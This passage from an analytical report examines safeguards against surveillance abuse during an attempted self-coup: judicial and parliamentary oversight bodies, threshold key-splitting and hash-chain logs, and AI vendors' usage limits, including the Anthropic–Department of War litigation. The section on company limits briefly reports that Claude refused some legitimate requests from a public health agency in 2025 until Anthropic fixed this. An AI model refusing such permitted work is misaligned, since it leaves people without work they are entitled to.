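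The Dutch board rejected requests about seven times as often as the British judges did. Part of the difference may be procedural. British judges asked for clarification in 93 cases, and most of those applications then passed, some after revision. The Dutch board also asks questions first, but nearly 70 percent of the requests it rejected passed later after revision. More than a quarter of its rejections of the civilian service's requests were for avoidable carelessness, such as missing information.

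A low refusal rate for surveillance requests could mean that agencies apply carefully or that judges approve nearly everything. Britain's IPCO, in its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report*, interprets the low rate as a sign of careful applications and rigorous judges. An overseer could learn more by secretly submitting a few deliberately improper requests and counting how many were approved, much as airports test their baggage screeners.

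Even an inattentive reviewer could obstruct a self-coup that needs many separate approvals. Yeo's arrest list had 14 names. If a reviewer had a 10 percent chance of detecting each false justification, and these chances were independent, the reviewer would have a 77 percent chance of catching at least one. If a single bulk warrant covered all 14 people, the chance would be 10 percent. Bulk warrants are therefore the weak point, and British judges refused none of the 80 in the table.

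### How a hostile government could weaken these bodies

A government can weaken an overseer without abolishing it, by controlling its funding. The British home secretary, who signs many of the warrants, also sets the budget of the judges' office and cut it by about 4 percent for 2025/26. The Dutch board gets its €2.15 million a year from the prime minister's ministry and now shares a building with it. There is no sign that either government has used this funding to influence the overseers' decisions, but a less scrupulous one could.

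An executive can also withhold information from overseers. In 2023 Britain's foreign secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. The commissioner challenged the refusal and got the documents in September 2024, two months after a change of government. The commissioner's office doesn't say whether the election led to their release. If a prime minister can hold out that long, the commissioner's right to see documents would be of little use in a self-coup.

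A parliamentary majority can also narrow an overseer's powers. In 2024 a temporary Dutch law ended one oversight board's advance review of some operations and instead gave another supervisor binding powers during and after them. Germany has better protection against this, because Constitutional Court rulings require independent review, and in late 2024 parliament wrote the court's size and its judges' terms into the constitution. But this protection depends on the court staying independent, and Poland's constitutional court lost its independence after Law and Justice took office.

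### Dismissals in the United States

President Trump used a more direct method in January 2025, when he dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines how American counterterrorism programs affect privacy. The board has five seats with staggered six-year terms, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. The dismissals left it with one Republican and no quorum. A judge ruled in May that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling within six weeks. In the inspectors general's case, the judge declined to reinstate them because Trump could dismiss them again after giving Congress the required notice.

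In June 2026 the Supreme Court made such dismissals much harder to challenge. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled six to three that a law allowing the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance was unconstitutional. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected independent agencies, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the ruling will probably extend to similar commissions that can bring lawsuits, issue binding rules or decide claims.

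Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, so that voters can hold the president responsible. An independent spy chief could escape that accountability altogether, as J. Edgar Hoover largely did. But this reasoning, like the case for officers deferring to civilians, depends on the next election taking place.

The ruling leaves Congress two main options. One is to rely on judges. Roberts named the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of bodies without executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Federal judges with life tenure, whom the chief justice assigns to a special court, already approve wiretaps in foreign intelligence cases. The president can't dismiss them, but they can block only the surveillance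 that agencies ask them to approve. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, George W. Bush had the NSA intercept some Americans' international communications without asking this court, and the public found out from a newspaper four years later.

The other option is a separate body that watches the executive on behalf of Congress. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, is a model. The president can't dismiss its head, who serves for 15 years. But under a 1986 Supreme Court decision, officials whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so a surveillance watchdog built this way could inspect and report but probably couldn't approve or block an operation.

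In the United States, the power to block surveillance has to rest mainly with judges, and the power to inspect agencies with Congress. The two would need to work together, because judges can't block a program they don't know about. Inspectors could have found the surveillance program that George W. Bush never submitted to the court. A president might refuse to let inspectors in, but that refusal would be a warning to Congress.

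### Sharing control among parties

*Trump v. Slaughter* also exposed a flaw in rules on party balance. Smith (2026), in a commentary that welcomes the ruling, notes that no more than three members of the Federal Trade Commission may come from one party and that Rebecca Slaughter held a Democratic seat. That rule limits how many seats the president's party can hold, but it doesn't force the president to fill the others. A stronger rule would let opposition parties choose their own members. That could work in a parliamentary system or a congressional body, but the Constitution would probably forbid it for an American agency with executive power.

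An opposition veto means that decisions need at least one vote from outside the government's side. A panel with three government members and two opposition members could ensure this by requiring four votes. Portugal applies the idea to appointments, requiring a two-thirds majority in parliament to elect the council that oversees the intelligence services. A veto makes a self-coup harder but not impossible. Vladimiro Montesinos bribed opposition legislators in Peru, and a president would have to bribe only one member of such a panel.

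The veto also has to be hard to repeal. The chair of the Polish parliament's committee on the secret services used to rotate among parties, including the opposition. Law and Justice ended the rotation in 2015, soon after winning its majority and two years before Poland bought Pegasus.

Staggered terms are meant to stop one leader from appointing everyone. If terms are evenly spaced, the share of seats a leader fills is the leader's time in office divided by the length of a term. In four years, an American president would fill two-thirds of a board whose members serve six-year terms. To keep a president who serves eight years from filling more than half the seats, terms would have to last at least 16 years. Twelve-year terms, which the German council's judges have, would deny a majority to a leader who left within six years, but not to Viktor Orbán, who governed Hungary for 16. Long terms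 also don't help if the leader can dismiss members early.

### Emergencies and leaks

An outside veto could be dangerous if a terrorist attack or a military coup were hours away, so existing systems let ministers authorize surveillance in an emergency and have it reviewed afterward. The Dutch services used this emergency procedure for 2.9 percent of their requests in 2025, and they must destroy everything they collected if the board later finds the operation unlawful. In Britain, 264 of the 3,058 interception warrants were urgent, and a judge has up to three working days after an urgent warrant is issued to review it.

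These exceptions are useful against terrorists, but they can also help an executive attempting a self-coup. President Yoon gave up about six hours after declaring martial law, so a judge with a three-day deadline might not have reviewed any warrants by then. Destroying the data afterward doesn't free a legislator whom soldiers have already found and arrested. A better rule would require a duty judge to answer by phone within an hour, at least for requests to monitor legislators, judges or journalists. This would delay an agency very little in a real emergency.

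Leaks are a reasonable worry when politicians see secrets. The Dutch parliament's intelligence committee, the CIVD, is made up of party leaders, and in 2014 someone leaked information from it to a newspaper. Investigators never established who did it. Yet even the German government, which refused to give ordinary legislators classified figures, accepts that informing the parliamentary control panel adds very few people to those who know a secret. Committee members' time may be a more serious limit. Attendance at the CIVD's activities averaged 87 percent in 2025, which the committee calls relatively high.

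### Colluding parties and overmighty watchdogs

Parties that share control of surveillance may protect only one another. The Church Committee found that American presidents of both parties had received political intelligence from the FBI. Protest movements have no seats on oversight panels, and some parties can be kept off them too. Germany's Bundestag elects the members of its intelligence oversight panel by majority vote, and in 2025 it rejected candidates from the Left and from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), the largest opposition party. These are also the parties that the domestic intelligence service is most likely to monitor.

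Reserving panel seats in proportion to election results would prevent the exclusion of opposition parties. But Germany's domestic intelligence service has investigated the AfD itself as a suspected threat to the constitution, and an AfD member of the panel could warn colleagues about informers. One compromise would be to let each excluded party nominate a retired judge instead of a politician. The party would trust its nominee, who would have less reason than a politician to share secrets with it.

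A watchdog that reads every agency's files could also become powerful in its own right, as the FBI did under Hoover. A body that can only refuse requests is much less dangerous, because it can't begin surveillance or order an arrest. It can still be wrong, so someone has to be able to overrule it. Since July 2024, Dutch ministers have been able to appeal against some of the board's decisions to the Council of State, a high administrative court. They appealed once in 2025 and won, because the board had misunderstood how much data the service meant to keep. The board now explains every decision of this kind in far more detail, which has delayed some operations.

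## Cryptographic locks and tamper-evident logs

If an agency already holds the data, its staff can usually run a search even after a review board refuses the request. Cryptography can make outside approval a technical requirement as well as a rule. With threshold access, the agency stores the data in encrypted form, people outside the agency hold parts of the key, and the data can be decrypted only if a set number of them agree. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect whether someone later deleted or changed the record of a search, though it doesn't prevent the search itself.

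### How to split a key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key among several holders in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line but one point doesn't. Suppose the key is the number 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer draws a line that starts at a height of 5 and has a random slope, say 3. At steps 1, 2 and 3 the line's height is 8, 11 and 14, and each holder gets one of these numbers. The first and third holders can work out that the line rises by 3 per step, so it must have started at 8 minus 3, which is 5.

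In practice the shares are remainders after division by a prime number, so their size reveals nothing about the key. If the prime is 11, the shares become 8, 0 and 3. The first and third holders multiply their shares by 7 and 5, weights that depend only on their positions on the line. The sum is 7 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 71, which leaves a remainder of 5, the key. The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 8. Each of the 11 possible slopes would give a different key, so all 11 keys are equally likely, and no amount of computing power would narrow them down.

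To require five holders instead of two, the dealer replaces the line with a curve whose equation includes powers up to *x*⁴, which takes five points to determine. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026) describes a prototype that uses Shamir's method for camera footage. When the software detects violence, it encrypts the video with a new key, splits the key among the members of a committee, and logs their votes on whether to open the video. Once enough members approve, a computer reassembles the key. Someone who controlled that computer could copy the key, though it would open only that video.

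Threshold decryption avoids even this risk, because nobody ever assembles the key. The same small numbers show how it works, this time with remainders after division by 23 for the messages:

1. The public key is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. Anyone can use it to encrypt.
2. To encrypt the message 3, a sender picks a random number, say 4. The sender computes 2⁴ = 16 and a mask of 9⁴, which leaves 6, then sends 16 along with the masked message, 3 × 6 = 18.
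3. The first holder raises 16 to the power of 8, the holder's share, which leaves 12. The third holder raises 16 to the power of 3, which leaves 2. They publish only these results.
4. Anyone can now combine the results using the same weights as before. 12⁷ × 2⁵ leaves 6, which is the mask, and 18 ÷ 6 gives back the message, 3.

The key, 5, does not appear in steps 3 and 4, so the holders can open one message without enabling anyone to open the next. Real systems use enormous numbers, which should make it infeasible to work backward from a published result to a holder's share. This protection, unlike that of Shamir's basic method, would fail if someone solved the underlying mathematical problem.

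The holders can also create the key without a dealer. Each holder draws a random line, gives every colleague a different point on it, and then adds up the points received. The key is the sum of the heights at which the lines cross the vertical axis, and nobody calculates that sum.

*Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) uses both techniques in a design for auditing private cryptocurrency transactions. Police would need a warrant, but the paper stresses that the cryptography enforces only the number of key-holders required. Whether those key-holders insist on a valid warrant depends on the institutions they work for.

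### Five keys out of seven

Suppose seven people hold shares and any five can open the data. If a president has a 30 percent chance of capturing each holder, independently of the others, the chance of capturing at least five is 2.9 percent. If each holder answers a lawful request in time with a probability of 90 percent, the request succeeds 97 percent of the time. Other thresholds trade one kind of failure for the other:

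| Shares needed | President captures enough holders | Lawful request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 3 of 7 | 35% | 99.98% |
| 4 of 7 | 13% | 99.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.9% | 97% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.4% | 85% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.02% | 48% |

Requiring five of seven keyholders keeps the risk low only if the holders are independent. If one leader appoints all seven, they are likely to be compromised together, and the risk approaches the 30 percent of a single holder. Even a one-in-ten chance that the seven act as a block nearly doubles the overall risk, to 5.6 percent. A president who can fill just three seats with loyalists certain to cooperate needs only two of the other four holders, and has a 35 percent chance of getting them, which is worse than trusting one person. The choice of who holds the keys therefore matters more than the exact threshold.

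Governments have tended to split keys between their own agencies. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave investigators a way to decrypt them. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) recounts that two executive-branch agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury, were to hold the components of each chip's key.

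China is testing a system for tracing AI agents to the people behind them. It requires one disclosure from the Ministry of Public Security and another from a second state agency. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes the system, states that this is not a threshold scheme. Requiring two disclosures makes tracing harder and leaves a record, but a leader who commands both agencies can order both disclosures.

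The internet's domain name system already uses outsiders to control access to its master signing key, which is kept inside secure hardware. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of seven officers to activate the hardware, and they must come from separate organizations unaffiliated with the bodies that run the system. That threshold suits a key the whole internet needs, but it would be a poor choice for surveillance records.

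A high threshold can also lock everyone out. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, held an online election in which all three trustees had to help decrypt the result. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one of them lost his key, so the association had to void the election. It is switching to a threshold of two out of three trustees, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). With the probabilities used above, that change would raise the chance of successful decryption from 73 to 97 percent, but also the chance of capture from 2.7 to 22 percent.

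### How a deleted query becomes visible

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and finding another file with the same fingerprint should be infeasible. In a hash chain, each log entry's fingerprint also covers the previous fingerprint, so the latest fingerprint depends on every entry in the log.

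This toy example multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of the new query, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts at 1. Suppose an official later deletes the second query, a search for an opposition legislator:

| Query | Fingerprint in the original log | Fingerprint after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19 | 19 |
| 45 | 81 | – |
| 33 | 18 | 69 |
| 80 | 12 | 78 |

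If a court received the final fingerprint, 12, before the deletion, it will notice that the log now produces 78. With this toy rule, the official could easily invent a replacement query that restores 12, but a real hash function is designed to prevent that.

The chain is useless if the agency keeps the only copy of the fingerprints, because it can recalculate them all after a deletion. The agency has to send the latest fingerprint outside regularly, for example every hour to a court, the opposition and a newspaper, so that it can secretly rewrite only the last hour of entries. The recipients also need to compare what they received, or the agency could keep a clean log for the court and another for itself.

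A Merkle tree makes large logs easier to check. The agency hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint, the root, covers the whole log. To prove that one entry is in a log of a million, the agency needs to supply only 20 fingerprints, about 640 bytes. A judge can confirm that the log includes a certain order without seeing the other entries. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose fraudulent security certificates.

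When outsiders should know that a document exists but not what it says, an agency can publish a commitment, which is a fingerprint (hash) of the document combined with a long, secret random number. The random number stops outsiders from identifying short contents, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility until one matches. When secrecy ends, the agency reveals the document and the random number, and everyone can check that they produce the published fingerprint.

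None of these techniques reveals a query that nobody logged. Transparent decryption partly addresses this problem by combining the log with encryption. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) explains that several trustees hold shares of the decryption key and use them only if the request already appears in a public log. An official therefore has to leave a record before reading the data, unless enough trustees break the rule.

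### Protocols for secret court orders

Three research projects have applied these tools to surveillance. The projects differ in whether they only record a search, make a court's approval technically necessary, or limit what the search reveals.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a public record for American court orders that demand data from technology companies. Courts often seal these orders and then forget to unseal them. Court orders can also be faked, as when a Brooklyn prosecutor forged judges' signatures to keep an illegal wiretap running for about a year.

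In the design, a judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it, along with the date the seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to its data request and adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof might show, for example, that the email address in the request is the one the judge approved. The company does the same for the data it hands over. The Brooklyn prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge had posted a matching order.

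A proof is only 287 bytes. Creating one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking a simple one took a few milliseconds. An agency can also prove that its request matches one of 1,000 recent orders without revealing which one, and checking that proof takes about a third of a second.

The judges can also calculate national totals without revealing their own figures. Each judge splits their figure into 12 shares, one for each regional appeals court, and the 12 courts compute the sum together. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, their part of the work took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges issued more than a certain number of orders took much longer, but would be manageable for a report published once or twice a year.

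The costs are therefore not a serious obstacle. A bigger weakness is that an agency and a company could agree to post nothing to the log. Frankle and colleagues would rely on a trial judge to notice the missing record when prosecutors presented the data as evidence. That check would do little against a self-coup, because a president who wants to locate legislators doesn't need to use the information in court.

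Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, explore similar proofs for courts whose rulings are secret. People could confirm that an agency followed a rule they aren't allowed to read. But proof that the agency followed a rule doesn't show that the rule is lawful, and a president's lawyers might have written a bad one.

*Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, a 2014 Princeton CITP paper by Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh, goes further with a protocol that lets an investigator read a record only if the court has issued a valid order for it and published a sealed version of that order. The phone company that holds the record need not learn which one the investigator opened. If someone later challenges the search, the court can unseal the order to show what it covered. In tests, the protocol was reasonably fast even for data on a national scale.

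The "court" in this protocol can be anyone with the right key. In one example in the summary, a senior FBI official authorizes an FBI agent's request. The cryptography would work just as well, but the president could dismiss the official. Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, also warned in a comment on the summary that once a state labels a whistleblower a criminal, it has grounds for a genuine warrant.

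*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) aims to protect people whom an investigation sweeps up by accident. To catch a gang of bank robbers, the FBI had collected phone records from near three banks and looked for a phone that had been at all of them. It found one, but also received the numbers of about 149,999 innocent people.

Their alternative needs several agencies to cooperate. The phone records start with one layer of encryption per agency. Each agency in turn removes its own layer and adds a temporary one that always disguises a given number the same way. Once every agency has done this, they can see which disguised numbers appear on all the lists, and they decrypt only those. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can stop the search by deleting its temporary key. With three agencies and 150,000 records, the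 process took 10.5 minutes, compared with almost two hours for an earlier version.

A second protocol finds a suspect's contacts, their contacts, and so on. If each person has 30 contacts, three steps reach 27,000 people. The agencies therefore receive the phone numbers in encrypted form and decrypt only those that also appear on other lists. They don't follow connections through numbers with very many contacts, such as a pizzeria's, because two of its customers probably don't know each other. A search that returned 27,338 encrypted numbers took under two minutes.

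This protects bystanders well, but it protects the people a president is looking for much less. In the earlier example of dockworkers planning a strike, the protocol would hide tens of thousands of people who appear on one or two lists and reveal the nine who appear on all three. The nine would be safe only if one agency refused to take part. Segal and colleagues acknowledge that the protection disappears if all the agencies collude, and they suggest using three because there are three branches of government. Three agencies under one president would not be an adequate substitute.

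### Courts that still use paper

*Alice and Bob Don't Live Here Anymore* (Lear, 2025) notes that the literature contains several designs for lawful interception that nobody uses. One reason may be that courts lack the basic equipment. Frankle and colleagues assumed that every judge would have a digital signing key. Eight years later, *WarrInt* (Ukani, Greer and colleagues, 2026) found that the federal courts still had no system for issuing such keys. Clerks print, stamp and scan warrants, then send them as PDFs. The 94 federal districts choose their own procedures.

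A company that receives a warrant cannot reliably check that it is real. In 2023 a stalker used a forged warrant to get a woman's address from Verizon. Ukani and colleagues built software that adds a page of barcodes containing a digitally signed copy of the warrant's text. The company scans the warrant, and the software highlights any words that have changed since the court signed it. The barcodes survive printing and faxing, and the software caught every forgery in the tests.

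Such software would be a useful first step, because a log of court orders can be no more reliable than the orders it records. The software would also hinder officials who forge a warrant during a self-coup. It would not help if a judge or clerk misused a real signature, a case that Ukani and colleagues deliberately leave out.

### The objection to building new access points

Many security experts oppose any system that lets governments into encrypted phones or messages, however carefully it splits the keys. A store of keys that can open millions of devices would attract criminals and foreign spies. Some developers have replied that companies like Apple already protect similarly valuable keys, the ones that sign software updates. But Monteiro reports the counterargument that companies use those keys perhaps once a month, whereas police would want phones unlocked every day, so many more employees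 would need access to the keys.

Small mistakes in such a system can also be disastrous. When Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, presented a design for letting police unlock seized phones, the cryptographer Eran Tromer immediately found a way to abuse it. A criminal could steal a phone, copy its unlocking code to a fake one, and let the police seize the fake. When the police entered the manufacturer's answer, the fake phone would send it to the criminal.

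Real access points have failed too. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American phone companies, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency team, expects military cyber units to ask for access once police have it. It also doubts that people would trust every foreign government that demanded the same.

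Stefan Savage has proposed a design that lets police unlock a phone only after they have physically held it for some time, and the phone then shows its owner what happened. That would make it hard to screen officers secretly, and a delay of one day would have outlasted Yoon Suk Yeol's self-coup in South Korea. Under another proposal, decrypting each message would cost between $1,000 and $1 million in computing. A president could still afford to read one message from each of the 14 people on Yeo In-hyung's arrest list, for at most $14 million, but reading 100 messages from each of 10,000 officers would cost at least $1 billion. Both figures exclude the large initial investment that the scheme requires. The expense would restore some of the protection that AI removes by making messages so cheap to read.

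Monteiro finds that even people who work on these designs agree that none is ready for the billions of phones in use. He also argues that a perfectly secure access point would still impose a structure for surveillance on everyone, including people under no suspicion.

The objection is convincing for messages that the government can't currently read. Officers who use a well-encrypted app to discuss an illegal order are safe from interception, though not from a seized phone or an informer. Adding an access point with a five-of-seven lock would raise a president's chance of intercepting their messages from zero to somewhere between 3 and 30 percent in the example. It would also help catch a colonel planning a coup, so a young democracy with a restless army might weigh the objection differently.

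The objection is much weaker for data that a government already holds in readable form, such as tax files and travel records, because encrypting those records and splitting the key removes an existing access point. Segal and colleagues similarly apply their protocols to records held by phone companies but reject back doors in personal devices.

### What a lock can't prevent

Cryptography cannot stop an official from copying a file once the key-holders have opened it. The key-holders can reduce the damage by opening one person's record at a time, but a president needs to obtain the whole file on generals only once. An agency could also keep an unencrypted copy made before the lock existed.

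Agencies can also collect data outside the locked database. Abin, Brazil's intelligence agency, tracked phones with a commercial product, and George W. Bush's interception program bypassed the surveillance court. A threshold lock on the official database would not have stopped either one. Lawmakers would also have to forbid agencies to buy or collect data outside the locked system, and inspectors would have to look for violations.

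Soldiers can also arrest the key-holders. One phone-unlocking scheme in Monteiro's survey spreads approval among courts, nonprofits and randomly chosen citizens, but its designers admit that it would fail if police secretly coerced all the custodians. If unlocking the data requires five of seven key shares, three holders who fear arrest can make it permanently unreadable by destroying their shares, because only four would remain. That is a strong defense during a self-coup, but three corrupt holders could destroy evidence the same way. Putting some holders abroad would make them harder to arrest but would give foreigners influence over the country's investigations.

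A tamper-evident log depends even more than a lock on people acting. If a log shows during a self-coup that the president's aides are tracking legislators, a court or parliament has to respond within hours, and the president may ignore them. Estonia's X-Road shows citizens many of the searches that officials make, but a citizen who finds an improper search still needs an independent authority to complain to.

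The log may matter more to the president's subordinates than to the president. After Bolsonaro left office, prosecutors in Brazil could trace 887 phone searches to one sergeant's login. An analyst who knows that a court already holds the fingerprint of today's log can't count on a superior to erase the record of a search tomorrow. That gives the analyst a better reason to refuse to run the search, as long as they expect the president to lose power eventually.

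## Technology companies that limit government surveillance

Government agencies rent cloud storage, license AI models and buy spyware from private companies, which the president doesn't command. These companies can attach conditions to a sale or refuse to sell. They don't need new legislation to do this, whereas a review board or an outside key-holder usually would before it could block a search.

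### What a company controls after delivery

Companies have five main ways to limit surveillance. How well each one works depends mostly on whose computers run the software.

| Method | On the company's own servers | On a classified or customer-run system |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | The company can look for violations | Still binding, but the company can't see violations |
| Refusing to build a feature | Works | Works until someone else builds it |
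| Training a model to decline | Works | Works, unless the customer gets around it or retrains the model |
| Monitoring use | The company can detect and block misuse | Works only if the customer shares its records |
| Cutting off service | Immediate | The company can only withhold new versions and support |

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, uses a version of Anthropic's Claude made for national security work. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's suit against the department, calls the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit". According to the ruling, Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model it has delivered. Software gives each prompt a risk score, but the software can't block anything, and Anthropic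 can't see the scores.

Training is the main safeguard that keeps working on such a system, because a model keeps its learned behavior wherever it is deployed. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an appeals court ruling in a related case, Anthropic's restrictions have more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The California court discussed a 2025 incident, unrelated to surveillance, in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. A model that refuses some public health requests might still summarize one person's travel records, because that request looks ordinary.

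Spyware makers have more control than this, even when the customer runs the system. Phone companies keep fixing the flaws that spyware exploits, so an agency that stops receiving spyware updates will gradually lose the ability to break into phones.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets by itself. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

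In a public statement on February 26, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to mass domestic surveillance, partly because agencies can legally buy records without a warrant and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and accepted that the military makes military decisions. DW reports that a Pentagon spokesman said the same day that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal.

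Both men could be right, because "mass surveillance" has no agreed definition. If the term includes buying location records in bulk, a contract that allows all lawful uses would permit some mass surveillance. If it means only illegal interception, Anthropic's clause would have banned only what was already illegal for the department to do.

The department's more serious objection was to giving a supplier any say in its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception. If so, the department had good reason to worry about needing a company's permission in an emergency. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a role in operational decisions. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic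 had sought to restrict those decisions beyond its usage policies.

### The government's countermeasures

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defense work. He also threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defense. Amodei said the two threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

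Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for this boycott. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws.

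More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here". Agencies later discussed using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Officials' interest in the model makes it hard to believe that they expected sabotage from the company.

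### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two procurement laws go to different courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it.

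On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the person's motive is irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

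The government had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it couldn't, the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might subvert a future version. The appeals court accepted that training each new version gave Anthropic enough influence to pose a risk. Under this reading, training Claude to refuse surveillance could count as manipulating it, so effective limits like this are easier to treat as a security threat than an unenforceable clause, which an agency can quietly ignore.

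Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the 2018 law covers deception and sabotage, not restrictions that a company states openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force and keeps Claude out of the department's systems. Lin's ruling set aside the other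 designation and Hegseth's boycott, and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's wider ban.

Neither court required the department to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the department from using another company's model for domestic surveillance.

### What rival companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the concerns it had. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to allow all lawful uses on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. After heavy criticism, OpenAI said it had obtained changes to the contract, according to the blogger thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*.

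OpenAI says the amended contract forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a further agreement to use the model. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with security-cleared staff involved. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he later apologized for its tone. Google reportedly agreed in April to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose, under a contract that discourages domestic mass surveillance but gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions.

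On paper, OpenAI's amended terms address the purchased data that worried Amodei. But the public has seen only parts of the contract, and the word "intentional" could let an agency say it collected Americans' data by accident. OpenAI sought the changes amid the controversy over Anthropic, which suggests that one company's refusal can improve the terms its rivals get.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

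In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had said in May that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It opened a second review in response to the report, and seven weeks after the report it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

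Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers barred it from reading the stored recordings, so it relied on its own business records, such as billing data and internal messages, which supported parts of the press report. A cloud company can therefore enforce its terms without reading a customer's files, but in this case Microsoft needed journalists' reporting to know what to investigate.

The surveillance apparently moved to other servers. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands within days of the first report, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said Microsoft's decision did no operational damage. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

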